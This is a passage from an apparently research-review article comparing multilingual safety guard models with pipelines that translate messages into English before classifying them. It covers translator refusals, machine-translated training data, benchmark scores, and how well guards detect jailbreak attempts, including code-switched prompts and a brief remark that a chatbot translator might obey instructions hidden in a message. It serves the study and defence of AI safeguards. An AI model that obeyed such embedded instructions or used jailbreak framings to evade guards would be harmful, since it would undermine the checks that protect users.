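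A rate of 1% could still matter for a guard, because harmless messages are so common that a much smaller rise in false alarms can outweigh a gain in recall. But not all of the affected translations would cross the guard's threshold. Modern translators may also do better on everyday text than these rates suggest. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), a dataset of serious English–German translation errors, reports that language models rarely produce explicitly toxic errors, so its examples had to be created by inserting slurs and offensive adjectives into neutral translations.

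### Toxicity that the translator removes

*Omnilingual MT* concludes that translation reliably preserves the toxicity of the source text. The test doesn't support the full claim, because it flags only increases in toxicity and clean sentences have almost none to lose. Costa-jussà and colleagues exclude deleted toxicity from their definition.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure directly how much harmful content is lost when text is translated into English. The closest is *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), which gave language models examples of how to translate offensive Singlish, the English-based everyday speech of Singapore, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The examples helped the models keep explicit toxicity while preserving the general meaning, and GPT-4o mini did best. Implicit toxicity remained hard to detect and could still be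 lost.

Automatic checks for harm lost in translation are possible. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) tests language models that compare an English sentence with its German translation and report serious errors, including toxicity that the translator introduced, deleted or mistranslated. One prompt instructs the models to report no error when uncertain, which suits a translation service better than a safety filter. Such a checker also has to handle both languages, and if it can detect that a translation has lost a threat, it could probably classify the original directly.

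### When the translator refuses

Dedicated translation models such as NLLB have no training in refusing requests. General chatbots do, and in *Translate, then Detect*, Bell and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.1 8B declined to translate some toxic comments. They ran every translation through Minos, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is a refusal. They counted a translation as a refusal if the probability exceeded 0.95:

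refusal rate = (translations with a refusal probability above 0.95) / (all translations)

To check the detector, people read up to 5% of the flagged outputs for each dataset, with a minimum of ten. Of the outputs they read, 100% were real refusals in Thai and German, 75% in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Levantine Arabic. (The paper's text calls the Ukrainian result perfect, but its table gives 70%.) The true refusal rate in Arabic may therefore be less than half the measured one, unless Minos also missed many refusals, which this check could not reveal.

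The team then fine-tuned the same Llama model on TowerBlocks, a collection of translation examples. The measured refusal rate fell in every language. Annotators also read the new model's translations of the comments they had checked earlier and found no refusals. This sample contained only comments that had caused problems before, so it can't rule out new refusals on other comments.

With the fine-tuned translator, the AUC of the whole pipeline rose in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of web text. Bell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can make detection worse in low-resource languages. The training data may be responsible, since fine-tuning Llama on a narrow set of languages could have weakened it in the others. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar weakness in TowerInstruct, a related translation model that supports only a few major languages, while preparing data for PolyGuard.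 When it translated 1,725 English prompts into Hindi, which it doesn't support, GPT-4o rated 1,691 of the translations as bad, compared with 69 for NLLB.

The loss of accuracy may also be only apparent. Many of the low-resource languages had an AUC below 0.5, possibly because their labels were reversed. If so, a fall in AUC would be an improvement.

### Could a refusal serve as a warning?

A translator that refuses has usually detected something sensitive, so an operator might treat the refusal as evidence of harm, but this would miss any harmful text that the model does translate. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested nine leading models on ordinary tasks that involved harmful material. In the translation task, the models produced harmful output for 51% of the items on average, so they could have refused at most 49%.

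Translators also refuse harmless text. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that, on a standard set of ordinary sentences, the older models GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 returned nothing for 0.55% and 0.12% of translations, respectively. The sentences they failed to translate concerned subjects such as drugs, killings and explosives. Neither model refused consistently. For example, "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated into Polish, but translating it into Czech triggered a content filter.

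These rates come from different models and texts, so this calculation is rough. Suppose a translator refuses 49% of harmful messages and 0.55% of harmless ones, and 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful. It will refuse 49 harmful messages and about 549 harmless ones. A refused message then has about an 8% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.1% for messages in general. That is high enough to justify sending the message to a second translator or a direct classifier, but too low to justify blocking it automatically. At the very least, the guard should never score the translator's refusal as if it were the user's message.

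Operators who want fewer refusals can change the instructions instead of the model. *CREST* (2025), which presents a multilingual guard, reports telling translators to be faithful however sensitive the content was, but acknowledges that subtle cultural cues may still have been lost. Eliminating refusals also removes the warning they gave, so the English classifier has to detect the harm from the translation alone.

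### Training a translator on harmful text

A translator that never refuses may still translate harmful text badly if its training data contained little of it. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected this of mBART-50, the model they chose for X-Guard. They used Google's translator to put about 39,000 English responses to safety-test prompts, many of them harmful, into 132 languages. They then trained mBART-50 on the resulting pairs, about five million in all, to translate the text back into English.

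| Measure | Languages mBART-50 already covered | Languages new to it |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap, higher is better) | 22.56 → 39.72 | 3.62 → 19.07 |
| chrF (character overlap, higher is better) | 40.09 → 56.61 | 15.01 → 39.23 |
| Translation edit rate (lower is better) | 415.64 → 373.30 | 1,206.21 → 342.92 |

mBART-50 improved in languages it already covered, which fits the idea that it had lacked harmful vocabulary. But the test text was also English responses that Google had translated, so the model could have improved by learning the style of those responses or of Google's translations. A second model trained on the same amount of harmless text would have helped separate these explanations.

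The edit rate still shows a problem. It counts the changes needed to turn the output into the reference translation, per 100 words of the reference. If the two texts are equally long, replacing every word takes at most 100 changes per 100 words, so a rate above 300 means the output was, on average, more than three times as long as the reference. The most likely cause is that the model sometimes repeated itself at length. A few such outputs could greatly raise the average while most translations remained usable.

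Upadhayay and Behzadan blame translation failures for low safety scores in several languages. They also say that relying on Google's translations limits how well the guard recognizes native slang and culturally specific harm. Google's Hausa translation of an English insult is unlikely to be the insult a Hausa speaker would choose.

### Evidence that harm survives

The best evidence that translation preserves harm comes from Kumar and colleagues, who developed PolyGuard. They took 50 translated texts in each of 16 languages and had three annotators per text rate the translation's quality and label both the translation and its English source as harmful or safe. Agreement between the majority labels for the two versions averaged 0.94 (Krippendorff's alpha).

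Alpha compares the observed disagreement, *D*_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*_e:

α = 1 − *D*_o / *D*_e

The sample was balanced between harmful and safe texts, so *D*_e is about 0.5. If one label in 50 changes, *D*_o is 0.02 and alpha is 0.96, which was the score for seven of the languages. French, Spanish and Swedish scored 1.0, so none of their labels changed. Five other languages scored 0.91 or 0.92, which means about two changes each, and Japanese scored 0.76, which means about six. In total, roughly 23 of the 800 labels changed. Even if every change turned a harmful text into a safe one, translation would have hidden the harm in only about 6% of the harmful texts.

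This is far better than X-Guard's results would suggest, even though annotators gave the translations an average of 81 out of 100. A translation can contain several mistakes and still be an obvious request for help with a crime.

However, the same annotators labelled both versions. Someone who has just read the English knows what a garbled translation is supposed to mean and will probably give it the same label, but a classifier given only the translation doesn't have the English to help it. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, which suggests that their standards were quite different but that each used the same standard for both versions. Having separate groups label the two versions would have been a harder test of the translations.

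### Why translating into English is harder

Kumar and colleagues tested translation out of English, whereas a guard that translates first translates into English. Their English sources were mostly in standard spelling, and modern translators handle standard English very well. The translators then had to produce only one recognisable version of the harm in the other language. For "stupid", any of a dozen Hindi words might work, so a translator can use the most common one.

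A machine translator working into English has to interpret whichever word the user chose, which may be a regional insult, a new euphemism or a word with a private meaning among teenagers. Hindi speakers often type in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling, so *pagal* ("crazy") may also appear as *paagal* or *pagl*. The spelling used may not be in the translator's training data, and the language identifier may not recognise it as Hindi. Dan and colleagues list dialect and mixed-language text among the inputs most vulnerable to translation errors, and conclude that translation isn't a neutral preparatory step.

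Messages first written in Tamil or Yoruba also contain different kinds of harm from those in an English dataset. The harm may depend on caste, religion or local politics, so even an accurate English translation may contain nothing that an English classifier learned to recognise. PolyGuard covers 17 languages but no low-resource ones, which its developers attribute to a lack of good models for those languages.

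The studies that translated into English also avoided much of the difficult text. Kobellarz and Silva corrected spelling automatically, then removed comments with fewer than ten words and those with less than half of their words in a dictionary. These filters removed about a quarter of the comments. Roy and colleagues kept only comments in a single language with simple punctuation, and excluded any with usernames, links or hashtags. To measure how often harm remains recognisable after translation, researchers would need to keep the short, misspelt and mixed-language messages, and ask English speakers who haven't seen the originals to judge the translations.

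## How well do multilingual guard models work without translation?

The best multilingual guard models now detect harm almost as well in major languages as in English, but they do worse in languages with little training data. They classify messages without translating them, but nearly all were trained on machine-translated examples. Operators are therefore often choosing between translating once, before training, and translating every message a user sends.

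### Building a guard from translated examples

PolyGuard follows the most common method, which is to translate labelled English data. Kumar and colleagues started with WildGuardMix, an English collection of chatbot prompts and replies. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o labelled the kinds of harm in each text, and Llama 3.1 405B settled disagreements. Two translation models then translated the texts into 16 languages, which produced 1.47 million samples. Each translation kept the labels of its English original.

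They added 0.43 million samples from public collections of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o alone labelled these, because Llama Guard 3 did badly outside English. The most common harms in these conversations are sex crimes and sexual content, while in WildGuardMix they are non-violent crime and hate. The team then fine-tuned three general language models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the combined data. PolyGuard reads a prompt and a reply and writes whether each is harmful, what kind of harm it contains, and whether the reply is a refusal.

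A translated example may be in perfect Hindi and still be about American life. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, tried to correct this at NVIDIA by adapting examples to a culture before translating them:

1. A language model separates culture-specific examples from general ones. A question about how to rob a house is general, while a request for a joke about Jews is culture-specific.
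2. A second model rewrites the culture-specific examples for the target culture, still in English. In the version for India, the joke is about Sardars, a term for Sikh men.
3. Four models vote on whether the rewritten text is harmful. The team keeps it only if the vote matches the original label.
4. Google Translate translates the examples into eight languages.
5. Google Translate also translates them back into English, and an English guard labels the English text from before and after the round trip. If the labels differ, the team discards the example.

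The fifth step filters out bad translations, but it also removes good ones whose harm is hard to express in English. A guard that translates first would tend to miss such messages, so the filter leaves the direct guard with few examples of the harm it is best placed to catch.

*MrGuard* describes a guard built by training Llama 3.1 8B to write its reasons before its label. Its developers used back-translation in preparing the training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote reasons for the labels on about 30,000 English prompts and translated some of the prompts into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. It then labelled each translation again, and the developers discarded those whose label had changed.

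Next, GPT-4o-mini rewrote prompts to include slang and references to local places, food and institutions. The team translated these back into English and measured their cosine similarity to the original prompts. Prompts with a similarity above 0.85 counted as easy, those between 0.7 and 0.85 as harder, and the rest as hardest. The team trained the guard on the easy prompts first and the hardest last. Low similarity can also mean that the rewriting changed the prompt's meaning, so some of the hardest examples may be wrong.

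During this practice, the guard earned a reward for each answer:

*R* = *R*_format + *R*_correct + *R*_reasons + *R*_language

The first term is 1 if the answer has the right format and −1 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on whether the label is right. The third is a small helper model's score for how well the guard's reasons support a verdict, which is added if the guard's verdict is correct and subtracted if it is wrong. The last term adds 0.5 or 1 for reasoning in the user's language on the two harder groups of prompts. Suppose the guard reasons in Arabic on one of the hardest Arabic prompts, and the helper gives its answer 0.8. The total is 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 3.8 if the verdict is correct and 1 − 1 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.2 if it is wrong.

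### Covering languages without labelled examples

Translating a training set into 100 languages is expensive, and translation quality is lowest in the languages that most need it. *CREST* describes a guard trained on 13 languages to cover 100. Its developers translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R, the multilingual encoder that performed badly at search until researchers trained it for that task. They averaged the vectors for each language to give it a single position in the shared space, then used an algorithm to group the languages into eight clusters. From each cluster, they picked one or two languages with plenty of data. They translated about 30,000 English examples into the chosen languages and trained XLM-R on them to label messages safe or unsafe. The training data includes no Marathi, for example, so the guard relies on what it learned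 from Hindi, which is nearby in the shared space.

The Qwen team relied more on scale, training on 1.19 million samples according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Language models wrote many of the prompts, including pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", to keep the guard from learning to treat "make" as a sign of harm. The team labeled the samples by a vote among several Qwen models and translated some of them with its own system. The guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up almost half of the training data and 13 languages make up 94%, so it covers the rest mainly through transfer.

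The team trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, and labelled a text "controversial" if the two models classified it differently.

| Guard | Parameters | Languages in its safety training | Main source of non-English examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 0.5 to 8 billion | 17 | Machine translation, plus real conversations |
| CultureGuard | 8 billion | 9 | Cultural adaptation, then machine translation |
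| CREST | 0.28 or 0.56 billion | 13 | Machine translation |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 to 8 billion | More than 13 | Machine translation and other multilingual data |
| MrGuard | 8 billion | 5 | Translation and rewriting by GPT-4o-mini |

Retrieval researchers train search models in much the same way. The student model in Translate-Distill, for example, also learned from translated text with labels made in English. But a search model learns from graded scores, so a slightly wrong translation may not change much. A guard usually learns from a yes-or-no label, so if the translation loses the threat, the guard learns to treat a harmless sentence as harmful. Guard developers therefore put so much work into rechecking labels after translation.

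Checks on translated data can also fail. *HaloGuard 1.0* translated its data into 46 languages and used a language model to reject translations that had softened a harmful request. In an Amharic trial, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. *HaloGuard 1.0* switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so the languages with the least reliable translation got the least checking.

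In the retrieval tests on Chinese, Persian and Russian, training on translations and translating the documents gave almost the same results. The equivalent test for guards would compare a multilingual guard with an English guard that judges translated messages. Joshi and colleagues had what they needed for this test, but they ran their English guard only on messages in the original languages. Their results show how much translated training data helps a guard that classifies messages directly, but not whether it works better than translating first.

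### What translated training data adds

Their English guard had an average F1 score of 64.22 on eight multilingual tests (F1 scores in this section are out of 100). A guard built on the same underlying model, but trained on translated data without cultural adaptation, scored 81.69. Cultural adaptation raised this to 82.78. Adding synthetic jailbreak prompts and more filtering brought the final guard to 84.17, just ahead of PolyGuard's 83.10.

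Part of the 17-point gain seems to come from undoing the harm of training in English. Joshi and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B chatbot to act as a guard, without any safety-classification training. It scored 77.56 on prompts from their own test set, while the English guard built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.92. The MrGuard paper also reports that training only on English data hurt guards in other languages. A large lead over an English-trained guard may therefore partly reflect the weakness of that baseline.

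The evidence for cultural adaptation is much weaker. The average gain was 1.1 points. The largest, from 74.85 to 78.88, came on prompts that Kumar and colleagues had translated from English without adapting. On RTP-LX, which was meant to capture culturally specific toxicity, the score fell by half a point. The additional examples may have helped more than their cultural content did. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, and some changed little or nothing.

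PolyGuard's best version, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, scored 87.12 at detecting harmful requests in 17 languages, compared with 67.98 for Llama Guard 3. However, the test prompts come from the same English dataset as most of PolyGuard's training data. On other safety and toxicity tests, PolyGuard averaged 74.88 and Llama Guard 3 averaged 61.03. The best competitor on those tests, an older guard trained in English called Aegis-Defensive, averaged 70.54, only about four points behind PolyGuard.

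Results on RTP-LX show how much performance differs between languages. The dataset has more than 1,000 prompts in each language, translated and annotated by people. The table gives F1 scores from the Qwen team's report, counting messages that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial" as unsafe.

| Guard | English | Spanish | Arabic | Average of 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 48.3 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
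| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.3 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 89.0 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 90.2 | 85.3 | 75.7 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 91.6 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 83.9 |

WildGuard was trained on English data, while PolyGuard was trained mostly on translations of the WildGuardMix dataset. PolyGuard scores slightly lower than WildGuard in English but 68 points higher in Arabic. The Arabic gain can't be attributed to translation alone, because the two have different underlying models and PolyGuard was also trained on real conversations. Llama Guard 3 performs about equally badly in every language.

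Qwen3Guard's scores depend on how the operator treats the "controversial" label. If the operator counts messages with that label as safe instead of unsafe, the 8B model's F1 falls from 92.1 to 74.8 in English, and from 83.9 to 43.9 in the 30 other languages. The guard apparently labels many harmful messages in those languages controversial rather than unsafe. An operator who chose this looser setting after testing it only in English would get a far weaker guard in other languages.

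### What improves transfer, and what limits it

Increasing a guard model's size improves its scores more in other languages than in English. On RTP-LX, the largest version of Qwen3Guard scores 1.9 points higher than the smallest in English and 11.7 points higher in the 30 other languages. Doubling the size of CREST raised its average score by 2.6 points in English and by 3.3 points in 11 low-resource languages it had not been trained on. Its score rose by 7 points in Thai and almost 5 in Hausa.

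The larger CREST model scored between 82.6 and 86.3 in those 11 languages, against 86.3 in English. These scores may be too high, because the tests and the training data are both machine translations. Some of the tests also contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms don't lower the scores on those tests.

A guard model trained on a few languages can do nearly as well as one trained on many. Joshi and colleagues trained guards on different numbers of languages and tested each on 17. Training on English and Hindi alone gave an F1 of 70.71 on PolyGuard's test prompts. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised it to 78.59, while training on 12 languages gave 79.04. Arabic and Japanese also brought in two new scripts and more training data, so the number of languages may not explain the gain from adding them.

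Similar languages help one another, though less than one might expect. CREST's developers trained one model on Hindi and another on Chinese, then tested both on six languages from each of the two clusters:

| Training language | Indic languages | East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.26 | 85.07 |
| Chinese | 82.68 | 85.83 |
| Both | 87.61 | 87.36 |

Training on the cluster's own language improved results by 3.6 points for the Indic languages and by less than one point for the others. Training on both languages worked best for every cluster, perhaps partly because it doubled the data.

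The amount of ordinary text available in the training language also seems to matter. Models trained on Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi averaged 85.62, 84.84 and 78.03 respectively over 15 Indic languages. Hindi has the most text for a model to learn from, and Sindhi the least. The Hindi-trained model scored slightly higher in Sindhi (86.11) than the Sindhi-trained model (85.59). A developer with a limited budget might therefore get better results from good Hindi translations of the training examples than from poor Sindhi ones.

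A shared script also helps, because languages that use it have more word pieces in common. CREST was fairly steady in Galician and Slovenian, which use the Latin alphabet. Icelandic uses it too, but the larger model scored lower in Icelandic than in any of the other 10 languages. XLM-R cuts Icelandic words into many small fragments because of their complex endings, and the developers suspect that this makes the words' meaning harder to represent.

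Multilingual guard models need translations of both harmful and harmless examples in their training data. An early version of HaloGuard 1.0 was trained on translations of harmful prompts only, and it learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Its developers then translated the harmless counterpart of every harmful prompt as well. They also told the translator to identify each message's tone and keep it, because language models tend to turn slang into polite, standard prose.

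Removing bad translations from the training data has less predictable effects. When Kumar and colleagues did this, the Qwen2.5 version of PolyGuard got worse on most tests, while the Ministral version got better. They suggest that clumsy translations may prepare a guard for the messy text in toxicity tests. Their filter was also only 82% accurate, so it removed some good examples too.

### Natural text and local harm

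A guard model should learn things from real conversations that it cannot learn from translations, such as local insults and how people type. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training the Qwen2.5 version of PolyGuard separately on each kind of data. The first two columns show average F1, and the last shows recall on harmful messages from eight English and multilingual datasets.

| Training data | PolyGuard's own test | Other multilingual tests | Recall on eight datasets |
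|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 84.95 | 74.56 | 79.79 |
| Natural only | 64.69 | 74.63 | 82.26 |
| Both | 83.79 | 74.88 | 81.27 |

Training on natural conversations worked as well as training on translations on the other multilingual tests, with less than a third as many samples. It did much worse on PolyGuard's own test, which consists of translations. Adding natural conversations to the translated data improved the multilingual average by only 0.3 points. The two collections cover different harms and the team labelled them differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of natural wording. The higher recall could also come with more false alarms, which the team couldn't measure on those eight datasets because it used only their harmful messages.

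Mixed-language text lowered PolyGuard's score less than full translation out of English did. On another safety test, it scored 87.85 in English, 85.13 when the messages mixed languages and 83.00 when they were fully translated. The English words in the mixed messages probably helped.

CREST's evaluation includes a rare comparison of direct classification and translation on the same messages. It uses IndicSafe, a safety test in Indian languages whose labels reflect local norms. The larger CREST model scored 81.8 on the original messages and 84.9 on English translations, and the smaller one scored 80.5 and 83.7. PolyGuard scored 91.4 on the translations, so an operator would do better to translate first and use PolyGuard than to use CREST directly.

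That comparison favours translation partly because CREST is a small model. The developers didn't test the larger guards on the original messages, since most don't support these languages. A large guard that works well in these languages might match PolyGuard's result without a translator. Still, a guard advertised as covering 100 languages doesn't necessarily handle each of them better than a good English classifier with a translator.

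### Does reasoning help?

MrGuard did well in languages missing from its safety training. On RTP-LX, it scored 90.95 in its five training languages and 86.90 in French, Hindi and Swahili, which were not among them. GuardReasoner, which learned to reason from English examples only, scored 78.47 and 61.35 on the same two groups. WildGuard, which gives no reasons, scored 65.39 and 34.28.

It's unclear how much the reasoning contributed, because these guards also differ in their training data and underlying models, and the team didn't train a version of MrGuard that gives only a verdict. They did measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which raised the RTP-LX score from 84.05 to 89.27. Without the progression from easy to hard prompts, the score was 87.02.

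Reasoning in the user's language didn't make the verdicts more accurate. When the team removed the reward for it, the guard wrote mostly in English and did slightly better on two of three tests and slightly worse on the third. In effect, the guard could analyse Hindi text in English without a separate translation step. The team kept the reward because users and reviewers may want to read the reasons in their own language. However, GPT-4.1-mini rated 93% of the reasoning sentences coherent in Chinese but only 81% in Arabic.

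### Judging replies

Guards that do well on prompts may do less well on replies. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) introduces a guard for replies and collects other guards' results on PolyGuard's 17-language test. Some of these results come from slightly different versions of the test, so small differences in score mean little.

| Guard | Harmful prompts | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
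| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.0 | 65.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 73.0 | 63.5 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.1 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 84.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 4B | 88.0 | – |
| HaloGuard 2.0-Poly 0.8B | – | 83.1 |

The lower scores for replies don't necessarily mean that replies are harder to judge. Only 16.6% of the replies in this test are harmful, and F1 falls as harm becomes rarer. A guard with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have an F1 of about 86 if half of the replies were harmful, but only 78 here.

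Language makes less difference for replies than for prompts, at least among these 17 fairly well-resourced languages. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 78.4 on English replies and averaged 77.0 in the eight languages the report groups as "others". Translated training data also helped less with replies, raising the score on Joshi and colleagues' own test set by 6.5 points, compared with 21 for prompts. A reply is usually longer than a prompt and comes with the prompt as context, so the guard has more text to judge. But WildGuard still fell from 74.5 on English replies to 44.4 on Arabic ones.

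A guard can also score well on replies without relying much on their content. Lenin and colleagues tested this in English by giving an early version of their guard pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It classified both replies correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. Nearly all of the unsafe replies in its training data were harmful from the first word, so it had learned to classify the prompt instead.

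PolyGuard may also rely on the prompt when judging a reply. XSTest's replies are mostly safe answers to prompts that sound dangerous. On these, PolyGuard scored 63.4 in English and 54.2 in Chinese, while WildGuard scored 94.7 and 83.2. The early HaloGuard scored 68.0 in English. A guard that relies on the prompt would probably fail in any language, and translating the reply wouldn't help.

Lenin and colleagues corrected their guard with 106,043 new replies, including pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. They trained the multilingual version on about a million of PolyGuard's conversations, then applied the same kind of correction. Its 83.1 is five points higher than the best Qwen3Guard score, from a model with a fifth as many parameters. But they chose the corrective examples from the guard's benchmark failures, so the lead may shrink on new data. The guard scores replies as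 the chatbot writes them. *PGuard*, another guard from November 2026, also uses PolyGuard's test and RTP-LX for multilingual evaluation.

### The language of the policy

Some guard models apply a policy written by the operator, which can be in any language. A general safety policy may not cover local dangers. For example, telling an asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy sounds harmless, but it could expose a political refugee to arrest.

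*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a test by Pakzad and Nissani published by Mozilla.ai, used 30 questions about asylum, each in English and Farsi. Three chatbots answered them, and three guards judged each answer against the same policy, once in English and once in Farsi. FlowJudge and Glider score answers on five-point scales, while GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, passes or fails them. The table shows how many of each chatbot's 60 answers got a substantially different verdict when only the policy's language changed. For FlowJudge and Glider, this means the scores differed by at least two points.

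| Chatbot | FlowJudge | Glider | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 24 | 8 |
| Mistral Small | 1 | 32 | 13 |

The GPT-5-nano figures are averages of three runs, and the others come from one run each. Some of the changes may be random, since a model can judge the same text differently each time. But Glider changed its verdict on 37% to 53% of the answers, and its scores were usually closer to a human's with the English policy. FlowJudge's consistency is less impressive because it gave almost everything a high score.

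The language of the reply mattered too. The chatbots wrote different answers in English and Farsi, so Pakzad and Nissani compared the guard models' scores with scores that one of them had given. With the English policy, FlowJudge rated GPT-4o's Farsi answers above its English ones, with averages of 4.56 and 4.16 out of 5, while the human rated them lower, at 3.66 and 3.93. Glider made the opposite mistake. On its scale from 0 to 4, it rated GPT-4o's Farsi answers 0.9 points below the English ones, although the human saw a difference of only 0.13.

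With one rater and 30 questions, the test is too small to show how often this happens, but the results give operators a reason to test the policy's language separately from the user's. Two newer resources could support larger tests. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), also from Mozilla.ai, describes 120 pairs of asylum scenarios across English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto, with scores from native speakers. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) covers African languages. Its developers generated policies and conversations in English and then translated them, so a tester could vary the language of either one.

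## Can either method recognise jailbreak attempts?

Some guards that classify messages directly catch more than 90% of jailbreak attempts in published tests, though the highest scores come from guards trained on similar prompts. There is much less evidence on translating first, and most of it comes from one test of 100 prompts.

### Harmful requests and manipulation

A jailbreak attempt combines a harmful request with manipulation meant to make the model answer it, but either can occur without the other. Someone who asks outright how to rob a house makes a harmful request without manipulation. A writer who asks a chatbot to play a rude pirate in a comedy sketch tells the model how to behave but wants nothing harmful. A guard that checks only for harmful subjects may miss a well-hidden request, and one that checks only for manipulation may block the writer.

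Most guards label a whole message safe or unsafe. When a guard catches a jailbreak, you can't tell from the label whether it detected the harmful request or the manipulation. The difference matters here because translation can make one easier to detect and the other harder.

Translation can reveal a hidden request when a message mixes languages or uses one the classifier handles badly, because the classifier can then process it in English, the language it handles best. Translators also tend to regularise spelling and grammar, which can undo some disguises.

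When translation tidies a text, it can erase signs of manipulation, such as odd formatting, a sudden change of language or a phrase typical of known jailbreaks. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives some indirect evidence of this. Its English training data includes manipulative framings, but its developers left them out of the translated data, partly because they considered the framings specific to English. Manipulative framings written in other languages may likewise translate badly into English.

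Upadhayay and Behzadan, whose guard translates first, acknowledge that the translator adds a point of failure. If the translator is a chatbot, it might follow the message's instructions instead of translating them.

### Jailbreaks in Southeast Asian languages

In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested direct classification in English and nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Lao and Burmese. They collected about 30,000 English prompts and translated them with Google Translate. The test set contained 80,601 ordinary unsafe prompts, 16,410 jailbreak prompts and 169,433 harmless ones. The table gives recall for three existing guards, along with false positive rates calculated from each guard's published precision and recall.

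| Guard | Unsafe prompts in English | Unsafe prompts in the other nine languages | Jailbreak prompts in all ten languages | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.8% | 49.6% | 41.0% | about 1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.7% | 29.4% | 21.9% | about 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45% | 45% | 45% | about 46% |

The smallest guard looks steady, but it flagged harmless prompts as often as unsafe ones, so its verdicts were worth almost nothing.

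Shan and colleagues compare jailbreak prompts in all ten languages with ordinary unsafe prompts in English. They report that recall was 18 percentage points lower on the jailbreaks for Llama Guard 3 8B and 38 points lower for OpenAI Moderation. Much of that gap comes from the change of language, because recall on jailbreaks was only 8.6 and 7.5 points lower, respectively, than on ordinary unsafe prompts in the other nine languages. Even these smaller differences are rough, because the ordinary and jailbreak prompts came from different English datasets.

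SEALGuard, the team's own guard, did far better. The team made it by taking a seven-billion-parameter model trained on regional languages and training it further on 5% of the collected prompts. Its recall was 97.2% overall and more than 95% for every type of jailbreak, and it flagged about 0.6% of harmless prompts.

At best, translating first would have restored the English originals of the ordinary unsafe prompts. It could therefore have raised Llama Guard 3 8B's recall on those prompts from 49.6% to at most 58.8%, still far below SEALGuard's.

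However, SEALGuard's training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, and almost certainly included all nine types of jailbreak in the test. Before this training, the underlying model caught only 15% of the unsafe and jailbreak prompts. A 1.5-billion-parameter version reached 96.5% after the same training, which suggests the patterns were easy to learn. The results therefore provide little evidence of how SEALGuard would handle an unfamiliar jailbreak.

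The low false positive rate is also weak evidence that a guard can tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts that resemble them, because the harmless prompts in the test were ordinary instructions. A guard that flagged every manipulative framing, whatever the request, could score well on the jailbreak prompts and still produce few false positives here. It might also block harmless requests such as the writer's pirate sketch.

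### Messages that mix languages

Earlier research reviewed in *MrGuard* found that the choice of language and the mixing of languages can both weaken chatbots' safeguards. Upadhayay and Behzadan tested guards on 100 prompts, half safe and half unsafe, which mixed Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese in one fixed format. X-Guard, which translates before classifying, was 83% accurate, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B, which read the original prompts.

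Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, even with so few prompts. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 74% to 89% for X-Guard and 52% to 71% for Llama Guard. But accuracy doesn't show which mistakes each guard made. The paper also gives F1 scores of 82.49 and 55.59. If these are averages over the safe and unsafe classes, only two sets of counts fit each guard:

| Guard | First possibility | Second possibility |
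|---|---|---|
| X-Guard | Caught 33 of 50 unsafe prompts, no false alarms | Caught all 50, wrongly flagged 17 of 50 safe prompts |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Caught 12 of 50 unsafe prompts, no false alarms | Caught all 50, wrongly flagged 38 of 50 safe prompts |

The first possibility is much more likely for Llama Guard, which misses many harmful messages in other tests but rarely raises false alarms. X-Guard's scores don't show which kind of mistake it made.

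The test also suited X-Guard. Its language detector recognises this format, so the translator handles each part separately, while Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support any of the five languages. The two guards use different classifiers as well, so translation may not be the reason for X-Guard's lead. Running Llama Guard 3 on X-Guard's translations would have helped separate the two explanations.

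*MrGuard* reports tests of six direct-classification guards on unsafe prompts from an existing multilingual collection. The table gives their F1 scores out of 100. The last column uses the same kind of format as the X-Guard test.

| Guard | English | One language at a time, average | Code-switched | Fixed mixed-language format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
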